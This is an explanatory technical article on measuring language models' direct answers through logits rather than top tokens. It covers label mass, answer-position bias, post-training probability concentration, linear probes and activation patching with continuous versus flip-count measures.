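# Continuous logit measures for models whose direct answers barely vary

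## What is a direct answer, and how is it read from a model?

Researchers often study a language model by asking it closed questions, such as multiple-choice items with lettered options or questions that permit only Yes or No. The simplest thing to record is the token (a word or piece of a word) that the model ranks first. But some models, when they have to answer immediately, rank the same token first on nearly every question, or rank first a word that isn't an answer. Recording only the top token then provides almost no information, even if the scores used to rank the tokens change a good deal from one question to the next. Continuous logit measures record those scores instead.

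### From a prompt to a token

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. To produce more than one token, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A prompt is the text this process starts from. A question tends to produce an answer because answers tend to follow questions in the training data.

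The probabilities are the last step of a longer calculation. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, keeps a vector of numbers for each token of the prompt, called the hidden state, and each of its layers adds something to that vector. One trip of the prompt through all the layers is a forward pass. At the end of it, as Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues set out in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), the model takes the hidden state at the last position, normalises it and multiplies it by a matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

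$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum in the softmax denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit changes none of them. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. A gap of 2 makes one token about 7.4 times as probable as the other, whatever the other tokens' logits are.

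A program can then choose a token by greedy decoding, which takes the token with the highest probability, or by sampling, which draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

### Answering at once, or after reasoning

A model trained only on raw text continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on questions with answers and on other instructions, a stage called instruction tuning. Jurafsky and Martin put the number of these examples in the hundreds of thousands. The tuned model usually takes its prompt in a chat template, a fixed layout of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. The first token of the answer comes right after the marker that opens the model's turn.

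In direct mode, the model must answer without writing any reasoning first. In chain-of-thought mode, it writes out its reasoning and then answers. The mode can greatly affect accuracy. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested two open models in both modes on the arithmetic word problems of the GSM8K benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of them in direct mode and 84.6% with reasoning, while Qwen 2.5 7B solved 19.8% and 89.2%.

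Written reasoning makes little difference on multiple-choice questions. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports an average gain across three models of 60.6 percentage points on GSM8K, but only 3.2 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, and 1.4 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Direct mode is therefore reasonable for studying how a model chooses among given options, but poor for studying how it carries out a long calculation.

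Telling a model to answer immediately does not always put it in direct mode. *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, notes that commercial systems such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still generate reasoning tokens internally before the visible reply. The study's open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, replied with five to seven characters on average and no reasoning. Experiments on direct answers should therefore use open-weight models, which are also the only ones whose internal states an outsider can alter.

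*Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models* (Li, Qiu and Xu, 2026) describes a shortcut that mixes the two modes. Evaluators append "Let me think step by step." to a question, then read the scores of the answer letters at the next position, before the model has written any reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right answer to 80.76% of the ScienceQA benchmark's questions in direct mode, but to 45.48% with the added sentence and the same readout.

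### Two kinds of top answer

Suppose a question permits the answers A and B, and suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the vocabulary contains only one other token, "The". A forward pass gives these logits:

| Token | Logit | e^logit | Probability | Share among A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 403 | 4.71% | 88% |
| B | 4 | 55 | 0.64% | 12% |
| The | 9 | 8,103 | 94.65% | – |

An argmax readout records only the highest-scoring token, either over the whole vocabulary or over only the tokens that count as answers (the answer tokens). Here the first method gives "The", presumably the start of a sentence such as "The answer is A", and the second gives A. Both are in common use, so a report that gives "the model's answer" without saying which was used is ambiguous.

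The label mass is the total probability of all the answer tokens, in this case about 5%. A has 88% of that mass, a share that depends only on the gap of 2 between the logits of A and B. If "The" had a logit of 20 instead of 9, the label mass would drop to about one in a million, but A's share would still be 88%. An argmax over the answer tokens therefore returns an answer even when all of them are very unlikely, so the label mass should be reported in its own column in the results. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines two kinds of first-token confidence, one from the raw probability of the chosen letter and one from its share among the letters.

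Adding up the label mass takes some care because "A" with a space before it and "A" without one can be different tokens, and longer answers can begin with the same token. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each permitted answer into tokens as it would appear after the actual prompt and count each distinct first token once. They call the resulting quantity option mass. For one of their models, Phi-3, all the permitted numbers began with the same token, so no readout of the first token could have told them apart, whatever the label mass. Many commercial interfaces also return only the most probable first tokens, 20 of them in the survey simulations of *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), so the probability of an answer outside the list must be estimated.

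A reply's first token can match an answer option without being the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". The first token is "A", but it is used as an article and does not select option A.

### When direct answers hardly vary

A degenerate answer distribution is one whose top token hardly varies between questions, or lies outside the answer tokens. It comes in three forms. Each has its own diagnostic, and they can occur together. (Why a model ends up in one of them, whether through its training or through the prompt, is a separate question.)

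In the simplest case, the model picks the same label on every question. To detect this, one takes the argmax over the answer tokens for each question in a balanced set, where each label is correct equally often, and computes the share of questions on which the model picks each label. Wiegreffe and colleagues balance their set by asking every four-option question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, so a model that always picks the same letter scores exactly 25%.

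When correct answers are not spread evenly across the options, the share of choices each option receives needs to be compared with how often that option is correct. Li and colleagues shuffled the contents of the options five times and found that, with the step-by-step sentence appended, the model chose the first option, always labelled A, 93.54% of the time. A was correct on 40% of the items, since about half of them had only two options. Accuracy on the shuffled items was 45.78%, barely above the 40% that always answering A would have given.

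The entropy of the shares condenses them into one number:

$$H = -\sum_k s_k \log_2 s_k$$

where *s_k* is the share of questions that label *k* wins. With two labels, *H* is 1 bit when each wins half the time and 0 when one always wins; a split of 94 to 6 gives about 0.33. The entropy has to come from the shares across questions, and not from the probabilities within a question. A model that prefers A by 51 to 49 every single time looks undecided on each question, yet its shares have an entropy of zero.

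In other cases the top token is not a permitted answer. The label mass and the argmax over the whole vocabulary show when this happens. Guo and colleagues quoted a multiple-choice item in a prompt and asked the model to forecast how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the only permitted replies. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1, and the five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. The model had begun to answer the quoted item instead of forecasting. Its top token was an answer letter on 118 of 120 such prompts and a permitted number on none. Guo and colleagues treat a median label mass below 0.5 as a warning.

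A low label mass is only a warning. On the ScienceQA questions that came with images, Li and colleagues report a label mass of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ with the step-by-step sentence and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ in direct mode. Yet the most probable answer letter in direct mode was correct on 83.49% of those questions. The order of the labels can therefore be informative even when their probabilities are negligible, but it isn't always. The forecasts that Guo and colleagues collected from Qwen3 did no better than chance when read at the position where the model was about to write a letter.

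In a third form of degeneracy, the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that they barely change even when the logits change a lot. The label margin is the logit of A minus the logit of B, whichever answer is correct. If the margin rises from 0 to 4, A's share of the label mass rises from 50% to 98%. If it rises from 8 to 12, the share only goes from 99.97% to 99.999%, which looks flat on a graph. The spread of the label margin over the question set, for instance its standard deviation, can be used to diagnose this. If the probabilities are stuck near 1 but the margins vary widely, the model does respond to the question, but the change is hard to see on the probability scale. If the margins are also nearly constant, the model responds little to the question, at least along this contrast.

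The spread also helps to judge an intervention. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) counted a change to the model's internals as having an effect only if it produced a shift of more than 1 nat (one unit on the logit scale), given that the typical gap between the two answers was about 3 nats.

One forward pass per question gives the full list of logits, which is enough to compute the shares, their entropy, the label mass and the margins without extra runs.

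### Copying activations from one run to another

Many of the experiments that need such a readout also change something inside the model and watch what happens to the answer. The standard technique is activation patching. An activation is any intermediate value in the network, a hidden state for example, and patching copies activations from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two landmarks:

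1. Source run: run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Destination run: run the model on "The Colosseum is in", which it would normally complete with "Rome".
3. Copy: during the destination run, overwrite the activation at one chosen place with the saved one, and let the rest of the forward pass proceed.
4. Compare: see how far the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" have moved from their values in the unpatched run.

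If the model's outputs move towards Paris, the copied activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating the patch at each layer shows where in the network that information is. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the patch can reveal only what depends on the landmark. Using the same sentence in Italian as the source prompt would instead locate the representation of the language.

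The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. If the Colosseum prompt is the clean one, the steps above copy an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, which tests whether the activation is necessary for the answer "Rome". Copying from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore "Rome". The two tests can disagree when an answer needs two components together, because corrupting either one breaks the answer but restoring only one has no effect. The two runs can also differ in something other than the question. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses a run with written reasoning as the clean run and a run without it as the corrupted run.

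Direct mode suits patching because the answer comes from one forward pass, at a position the experimenter knows in advance: the last token of the prompt. Information about the question must reach that position before it can affect the first answer token. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, traced this movement in Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model. Their prompts stated a rule (output "dog" if the number is greater than 5, otherwise "cat"), gave eight examples and ended with a new number. Patching at the new number changed the answer most often at layers 14 and 15, in 83% and 75% of cases, and had stopped working by layer 20. Patching at the last token changed the answer every time at layer 22, which shows that the information had moved from the number to the end of the prompt.

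In chain-of-thought mode, the answer has no such fixed position. It may come after hundreds of forward passes, and an early patch can change the text that all later passes take as input. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) patches only the final token and lists as a limitation that this does not trace effects through the reasoning. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) regenerates the whole response after every patch and uses a program to check whether the new text meets the requirement, so each run takes a lot of compute and yields a pass or a fail.

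Even with a single forward pass, the answer has to be read reliably from the output. Thavarasa and Sukumar counted a change of answer only if "dog" and "cat" together kept a label mass of at least 0.30 after the patch, because a patch that only disrupts the output can otherwise look like one that reverses the answer. They also included a model only if it got at least 85% of the unpatched prompts right. A model that gives the same answer to almost every question fails this condition on any balanced set of questions.

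## Why do some instruction-tuned models favour one direct answer?

A model can give the same direct answer to nearly every question because training has concentrated its probability on one token, because it is biased towards a certain letter or position in the list, because the answer format interferes with its answer, or because it has not worked out an answer. These causes can occur together, and they all produce much the same list of top-ranked tokens.

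### Post-training concentrates the probability

Post-training (instruction tuning and the stages that follow it) can concentrate nearly all of a model's probability on one way to begin a reply. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured this on the word problems of GSM8K. In Gemma4-31B-it, the instruction-tuned version of an open-weight Google model, the most probable first token had an average probability of 0.995, and the twentieth most probable had about 3 in 10 million. They also made the model start with a chosen token from the top 20 and finish the solution as usual. It solved 96.66% of the problems when it started with the most probable token, and still solved 96.63% when it started with the twentieth.

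The base model, which has not been instruction-tuned, spread its probability more widely across openers than the tuned model did, even though the choice of opener affected its accuracy more. Its accuracy fell from 70.01% with the first-ranked opener to 55.30% with the twentieth.

An argmax readout can detect little when the favourite token has a probability of 0.995. Even if a single rival token held all of the remaining 0.5%, its logit would be 5.3 below the favourite's, and that gap would have to close before the top token changed. Some tuned models are less extreme. On the same benchmark, the favourite opener had an average probability of 0.57 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 0.974 for Qwen3.6-27B.

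Kim and No suggest that reinforcement learning contributes. In the kind they studied, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and each attempt *i* receives an advantage computed from its reward *R_i* (apart from a small constant in the denominator):

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Training then raises the probability of every token, including the opener, in attempts with a positive advantage, and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. The most common opener appears in more successful attempts than any other, so training raises its probability most often. Kim and No observed its probability rising steadily during such training.

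This explanation is incomplete because the common opener also appears in most of the failed attempts, and the advantages within a group add up to zero. If the opener didn't affect correctness, the increases and decreases would cancel on average. Something must therefore favour it. The opener may slightly improve correctness (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 2.3 percentage points more problems with its first-ranked opener than with its twentieth), or it may gain an early lead by luck in small groups, which later training compounds. The comparison of the two Gemma models can't settle this because it doesn't separate reinforcement learning from the other stages of post-training.

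These openers are also words like "First", "Let" and "To" at the start of worked solutions. They matter for direct mode when the habit carries over and such a word outranks the answer tokens, but they don't show that post-training sharpens the choice among the answer tokens themselves. An older paper, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), has better evidence for that. It tested models on sentences that a single word or digit completes, such as one about drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The contents of the bag justify a probability of 50.2% for "red", but OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

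Across eight open-weight models, the tuned versions had much lower entropy within each question than the base versions. The average drop was 0.50 bits on the marble problems, 0.36 on other word problems and 1.19 on a task of picking a number from a range. On the marble problems, the tuned models had about half the entropy implied by the numbers in the problems. This drop moves the probabilities towards 0 and 1, but it does not by itself make an answer distribution degenerate, because a model that confidently names the more numerous colour still changes its answer when the numbers change.

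The same experiments provide the main evidence that instruction tuning is not to blame for every kind of degeneracy. Lovering and colleagues also compared the label mass of base and tuned models, counting spellings with and without a capital or a leading space. The tuned model had the higher label mass in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three tasks). On the marble problems, label mass rose from 0.39 to 0.99 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.38 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two exceptions were small drops on the number-picking task, from 0.82 to 0.78 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.95 to 0.91 for Yi 1.5 34B.

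Part of the gain may come from the prompt, because the tuned models were told to match their probabilities to the numbers and the base models were not. Still, a model tuned to follow instructions should tend to put its probability on the permitted answers. In these tests, the tuned models were less likely than the base models to have a top token outside the answer tokens, and more likely to divide probability very unevenly among the answer tokens.

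Newer tuned models can still assign almost no probability to the permitted answers, as Qwen3-4B did when asked for forecasts. Lovering and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, with prompts that made clear what kind of word should come next.

### A preference for a letter or a place in the list

Some models choose the same option whatever it contains. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on 678 four-option questions about the right course of action. The post-trained models picked the first letter shown about 95% of the time. Neither adding five or eight worked examples to the prompt nor asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, so this preference is not confined to direct mode.

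The models' logits still contained much information. The correct option was spread evenly over the four positions, so a model that picks the first option 95% of the time can get at most 30% right. Minder and colleagues added up each option's log-probabilities over several orderings, which cancels a constant preference for a position, and their 3-billion-parameter models then scored near 67%.

A model that always answers "A" may favour the token "A" wherever it appears in the list, or it may favour the first option whatever its label. Early work emphasised the letter. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that 20 models systematically preferred particular option letters, and they traced this to the models assigning extra probability to the letter tokens.

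Changing the labels while keeping the order can separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. A preference for a letter should change when the letter does. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran this test on 400 multiple-choice items from the examination for Ukrainian appeal-court judges, labelling the options with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. He showed only the options, which left a model little to go on except its response biases and the plausibility of each option.

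Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to avoid the first option, and it did so to the same extent under all three labellings:

| Model and option | Latin letters | Cyrillic letters | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first option | 9.2% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, last option | 41.5% | 47.7% | 31.0% |
| Nova Pro, first option | 18.0% | 14.7% | 18.2% |

The aversion to the first option is therefore mostly due to its position. The preference for the last option did depend on the labels, and was about ten percentage points weaker with digits than with Latin letters. Ovcharov concludes that the bias in his data comes more from position than from the label. However, he tested few models this way and read their replies through commercial interfaces, where some models reason before they answer, so his result doesn't overturn the earlier finding for models that must answer immediately.

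The most one-sided model in Ovcharov's study was Llama 3.1 8B, which chose A on 92% of the items when it could not see the question. Its accuracy of 29.2% was above the 25% expected from guessing, but only because A was correct 29% of the time. Ovcharov calculated that choosing each letter as often as the model did, without reading the options, would score 28.7%. He did not relabel the options for this model, so it could have favoured the letter A, the first position, or both.

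Letters can even weaken a model's preference for an answer position. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten language models write multiple-choice questions with and without lettered options. Without letters, the models put the correct answer first more often. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but the result suggests that removing the letters from a prompt may not remove the bias.

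Models also differ in which answer they favour. With the questions hidden, Ministral 8B chose A only 2% of the time, Pixtral Large chose B 46% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose D 42% of the time. A correction estimated on one model can therefore make another model's bias worse.

A model can also strongly prefer one place and still be sensitive to the options' content, so the strength of its preference is a poor guide to how much it has extracted from them. Ovcharov withheld the question and moved the correct option through the four places. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the correct option first to 65.0% with it last, and averaged about 36%, which is clearly above chance. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for a place and averaged about 50%.

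### The answer format hides a signal

The wording of the permitted answers can determine whether a model's response depends correctly on the question. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied this with short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They asked nine instruction-tuned models to answer Yes or No according to the story: seven sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B.

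Yes was the correct answer to 47.5% of 80 such items, and the models got between 35% and 52.5% right. Several nearly always gave the same answer. Qwen2.5 1.5B and DeepSeek 7B said Yes to all 80, and Mistral 7B said Yes to 95%. Qwen2.5 32B said Yes to only 18.8%.

Ding and Zhang then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the question from a model's hidden state. They trained it on stories that agree with common sense and tested it on stories that don't. The probe recovered the answer that the story supports from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt on at least 96.9% of the items for every model. Probes trained on randomly assigned labels averaged 64% to 69%.

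A second test compared two answer formats on three of the models. In one, the model answered Yes or No to whether the first thing causes the second. In the other, it chose between A and B, where each option named one direction of cause and effect. Entropy here is the average within a question, so a low value means the model was confident.

| Model | Format | Correct | Mean probability of correct answer | Entropy (bits) |
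|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes/No | 17.5% | 0.203 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | A/B | 100% | 0.979 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes/No | 50.0% | 0.522 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | A/B | 100% | 0.943 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes/No | 45.0% | 0.435 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | A/B | 95.0% | 0.940 | 0.11 |

In the Yes/No format, the two Qwen models often put a high probability on the wrong answer. The 14-billion-parameter model put more than 97% of the probability on one of the two words for 72.5% of the items, but got fewer than half right. Mistral's probability was less concentrated on one word.

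The A/B results look better than they are because the correct option was A on every item. A model that always chose A would have scored 100% regardless of the story. In the Yes/No format, the correct answer was always Yes, so Qwen2.5 7B's score of 17.5% shows only that it answered No to most items.

A further test suggests that a bias towards A is not the whole explanation, at least for that model. Ding and Zhang gave it the options "Yes, c causes e" and "No, c does not cause e", labelled A and B, with A again always correct. It chose A less than 40% of the time, so lettering the answers did not by itself make the model accurate. It did well when comparing two explicit directions, but badly when it had to accept or reject one.

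Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the property their probe learned was partly confounded with the form of the question. The probe's average accuracy fell to 67.2% when they trained it on one wording of the items and tested it on another, so it may have picked up features of the phrasing along with the answer.

They also used activation patching on the 42 items that Qwen2.5 7B had answered wrongly. They replaced the hidden state at the last token, after layer 27, with one from a common-sense item that the model had answered correctly. This corrected the answer on 24 of the 42 items. Using a hidden state from a random other item corrected 13, and using the item's own state corrected none.

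Layer 27 is the model's last, followed only by the normalisation and the final matrix, so the patched run produces the logits of the item that supplied the hidden state. The answer becomes correct whenever the two items have the same correct answer, so this result does not show that the right answer was present in the original run. A more informative intervention changed only the component of the hidden state along a direction that distinguishes a question from its reverse. Accuracy on the 80 items changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, which Ding and Zhang treat as inconclusive at that sample size.

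The gap between direct-answer accuracy and probe accuracy can also occur without instruction tuning. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B answered 48.7% of the items correctly with Yes or No, while a probe on its hidden states reached 99.4% accuracy.

Further training can also make a model lose the answer format. After Minder and colleagues trained two of their models further on chemistry texts, the label mass of the four option letters fell from 0.599 to 0.135 in one and from 0.857 to 0.123 in the other. The most probable tokens were now ones that begin prose sentences. On the questions about the right course of action, the first model scored 40.1% with the plain prompt and about 56% when the prompt supplied the beginning of a sentence that had to end in an option letter. The model could still tell the options apart, but it no longer tended to start its reply with a bare letter.

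### No answer has been computed

In the cases so far, the model's internal state contains some information about the right answer. Direct mode can also fail because the model has not yet computed that information. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and a problem with many steps may need more computation than they provide. Written reasoning lets the model store intermediate results in the text and use them in later passes. If the model in direct mode often responds before it has computed the answer, that would explain the large accuracy gap between the two modes on GSM8K.

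When nothing in the question helps a model decide between the options, its answer depends on whatever fixed preference it has. Ovcharov came close to creating this situation deliberately by hiding the questions. Without the question, Llama 3.1 8B chose A almost every time and got 29.2% right. With the question visible, it got 42.6% right on a sample from the same items. A model's preference for one option can therefore look stronger when it doesn't know the answer than it would on easier questions.

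A continuous measure can help only if the model has a signal that its top answer hides. Suppose a model's label margin is 4 when A is correct and 2 when B is correct. The top answer is always A, but the margin identifies the correct answer perfectly. Now suppose a second model's margin is also either 4 or 2, but depends on the length of the question instead. Its top answer is also always A, and its margins can have the same spread, but they contain no information about the correct answer. Variation in the margin is therefore useful only if it tracks what the experiment is about.

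If a probe or another answer format recovers the answer under suitable controls, the information was there, but if they fail, it may still be there in a form they miss. For example, Ding and Zhang left two related groups of items out of a probe's training on Qwen2.5 14B. The probe got only 8.3% right on one of the groups, while the model's own Yes/No answers to that group were all correct.

Correct answers after written reasoning don't show that the model already had the answer either, since it may work out the answer while it writes. On a version of the causal questions that asked about a "real" cause, Qwen2.5 7B gave the correct answer, Yes, on 11.3% of the items in direct mode and on 78.7% after it had seen worked examples with reasoning. Ding and Zhang attribute the gain to a general rule that the examples supplied, so the gain is poor evidence that the model had the answer before.

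### The same model behaves differently in different tests

A model's favourite answer can change with the task and the order of the options. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option in Ovcharov's legal questions, but tended to choose the second of the two colours in the marble problems of Lovering and colleagues. On the marble problems, GPT-4o mini favoured purple for all 100 combinations of numbers when the prompt named purple first, but tended to answer according to the numbers when white came first.

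Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Qwen2.5 72B answered Yes to 68.8% of the causal questions when they referred to a cause and to 23.7% when they referred to a "real" cause, although the correct answer was always Yes. Tuning can also shift the preference with little change in accuracy. On the 80 items whose correct answers were split almost evenly between Yes and No, the base version of Qwen2.5 14B answered Yes 28.7% of the time and was 51.2% accurate, while the tuned version answered Yes 80.0% of the time and was 52.5% accurate.

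Researchers therefore need to test whether direct answers vary with the exact model version, prompt and questions used in their experiment. A standard multiple-choice benchmark may miss a problem that appears with Yes/No answers, and variation in a base model's answers is weak evidence that its tuned version's answers will vary too.

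## What does the top-ranked answer miss in an experiment?

Suppose a model answers A to every question in a test set. If an experimenter alters something inside the model and records only the top answer, it will probably still be A, whether the alteration did nothing or moved the logits a long way. How much of the change in the logits goes unnoticed depends on how large the model's fixed preference is compared with its response to the questions.

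### Splitting the label margin

One can write the label margin of question *i* as a sum:

$$d_i = b + s_i$$

Here *b* is the fixed preference, which is the same for every question, and *s_i* is the part that depends on the question. Adding 1 to *b* and subtracting 1 from every *s_i* would leave the margins unchanged, so we need a convention to determine their values. For a balanced set of questions, a natural convention is to make the *s_i* average zero, so that *b* is the mean margin.

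An argmax over A and B gives A whenever *d_i* is above zero. It therefore gives A on every question if

$$b > \max_i(-s_i)$$

In other words, *b* has to exceed the strongest pull towards B anywhere in the set. As long as it does, the argmax is the same however much the *s_i* vary. Four made-up questions show the effect:

| Question | Correct answer | Margin *d_i* | *s_i* | A's share among A and B | Top answer |
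|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5.0 | +1.5 | 99.3% | A |
| 2 | A | 4.4 | +0.9 | 98.8% | A |
| 3 | B | 2.6 | −0.9 | 93.1% | A |
| 4 | B | 2.0 | −1.5 | 88.1% | A |

The model always answers A and scores 50%, as it would if it ignored the questions. A's logit exceeds B's by 3.5 on average, and no question brings the margin more than 1.5 below that average, which is too little to change the answer. But a cutoff of 3.5 instead of 0 perfectly separates the questions whose correct answer is A from those whose correct answer is B.

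Four questions are too few to prove anything. If the margins were unrelated to the correct answers, the two A questions would still have the two highest margins one time in six. A real experiment needs many more questions, and the experimenter should choose the cutoff using different questions from the ones being scored.

There is some evidence that real models' logits contain information that their one-word answers lack. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether a certain object was in a picture. The models answered yes or no, which conveys at most one bit. The researchers trained linear probes to estimate from the logits how much noise they had added to the picture. On synthetic images, probes using the top two logits (in practice Yes and No) had a mean squared error of 0.77 to 0.78, against a baseline of 1.00.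 Using the logits of all the spellings of yes and no, about 10 to 13 tokens, reduced the error to 0.10 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The improvement from the top two logits is modest, and the answer alone may account for part of it, since noise also changes the answer.

### Patching without a flip

Now patch question 4 with activations from question 1, and suppose that its margin rises from 2.0 to 4.1. The gap between the two unpatched runs is 3.0, so the patch recovers 70% of it:

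$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{destination}}}{d_{\text{source}} - d_{\text{destination}}} = \frac{4.1 - 2.0}{5.0 - 2.0} = 0.70$$

Suppose the reverse patch, from question 4 into question 1, lowers the margin from 5.0 to 2.9. That is a shift of −2.1 out of a possible −3.0, again 70%, though the two fractions need not match in a real model. The top answer is A before and after both patches, so the flip rate is zero.

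Either patch was unlikely to flip the answer. The forward patch pushes towards A, which was already the top answer. The reverse patch pushes towards B, but even copying the model's entire state from question 4 would only reduce the margin to 2.0, leaving A on top. A flip would need a shift of more than 5.0, or 167% of the gap. The flip rate is therefore zero because of the fixed preference, and it doesn't show that the patched activations are unimportant.

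The fixed preference does not affect the fraction recovered, because it cancels in each difference:

$$(b + s_{\text{patched}}) - (b + s_{\text{destination}}) = s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{destination}}$$

The same happens in the denominator, so the experimenter does not need to know *b*. If *b* were 0 instead of 3.5, the forward patch would move the margin from −1.5 to 0.6 and the reverse patch would move it from 1.5 to −0.6. Both answers would flip, raising the flip rate from 0% to 100%, even though the patches would have the same effect on *s*.

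This cancellation requires *b* to be the same in every run. If the source prompt has a different format or lists its options in a different order, the patch may carry over a different preference for A along with the information about the question. The two prompts should therefore have the same layout and labels.

### A large shift with almost no flips

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, applied a continuous measure and a flip count to the same patches. They used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one in more than 99% of cases. The logit difference between the two names averaged about 3.5, and a difference of that size makes the correct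 name about 33 times as probable as the repeated one.

Their source prompt was the same sentence with the two names swapped at the start. GPT-2 Small relies partly on whether the repeated name came first or second, so copying that signal from the swapped sentence should push it towards the wrong name. The correct answer is "Mary" in both sentences, which leaves little or no gap between the unpatched runs to divide by. Makelov and colleagues divide by the original logit difference instead, and call the result the fractional logit difference decrease:

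$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}$$

A value of 0% means no change, and 100% means the two names are tied. The flip count is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name. All the patches below are at the last token in layer 8. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately. A direction is a line through the space of activations, so patching along it leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

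| What the patch replaced | Average FLDD | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the hidden state, found by optimisation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| One direction in the hidden state, computed from a gradient | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The single MLP direction removed nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name but changed only about one answer in 24. A 50% decrease lowers a typical logit difference from 3.5 to 1.75, which still favours the correct name. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a shift matters because several components often contribute to the same signal. Three components that each lowered the difference by 1.75 would take it from 3.5 to −1.75, if their effects add up.

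In the last row, the mean decrease was above 100%, but the model predicted the wrong name less than half the time. Sentences that start with a small logit difference can have huge percentage decreases that pull the mean up, so the individual values are worth plotting too.

Makelov and colleagues present the direction behind the 46.7% decrease as an example of an illusion. They found it by searching for a direction that changed the output. Patching all the MLP activations had no such effect, so the layer as a whole does not normally pass on this signal. The direction combines a part that differs between the two sentences but cannot affect the output with a part that can affect the output but normally hardly differs between them. When they removed the first part, the decrease dropped to 13.5%.

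Their toy network turns an input *x* into three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so its output is normally *x*. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3). Patching from the second run into the first, along the direction that mixes the first two values equally, gives (2, 1, 1). The output is now 3, matching the source run. But the first value never affects the output, and the second is always 0 in normal use, so the patch changes the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Counting flips instead of measuring shifts would not have exposed this, because the patched output is the same as the source output.

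### A small effect that gets all the credit

A threshold can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose a question has a margin of 2.0, and patching three components lowers it by 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Patching any one of them alone doesn't change the answer. Patching them cumulatively in that order lowers the margin to 1.1, then 0.2, then −0.1, so the answer flips when the smallest contributor is added. An experimenter who recorded only flips might conclude that this component was decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that discrete measures can make significant contributors look unimportant, or make one contributor look solely responsible because it happened to push the margin past the threshold.

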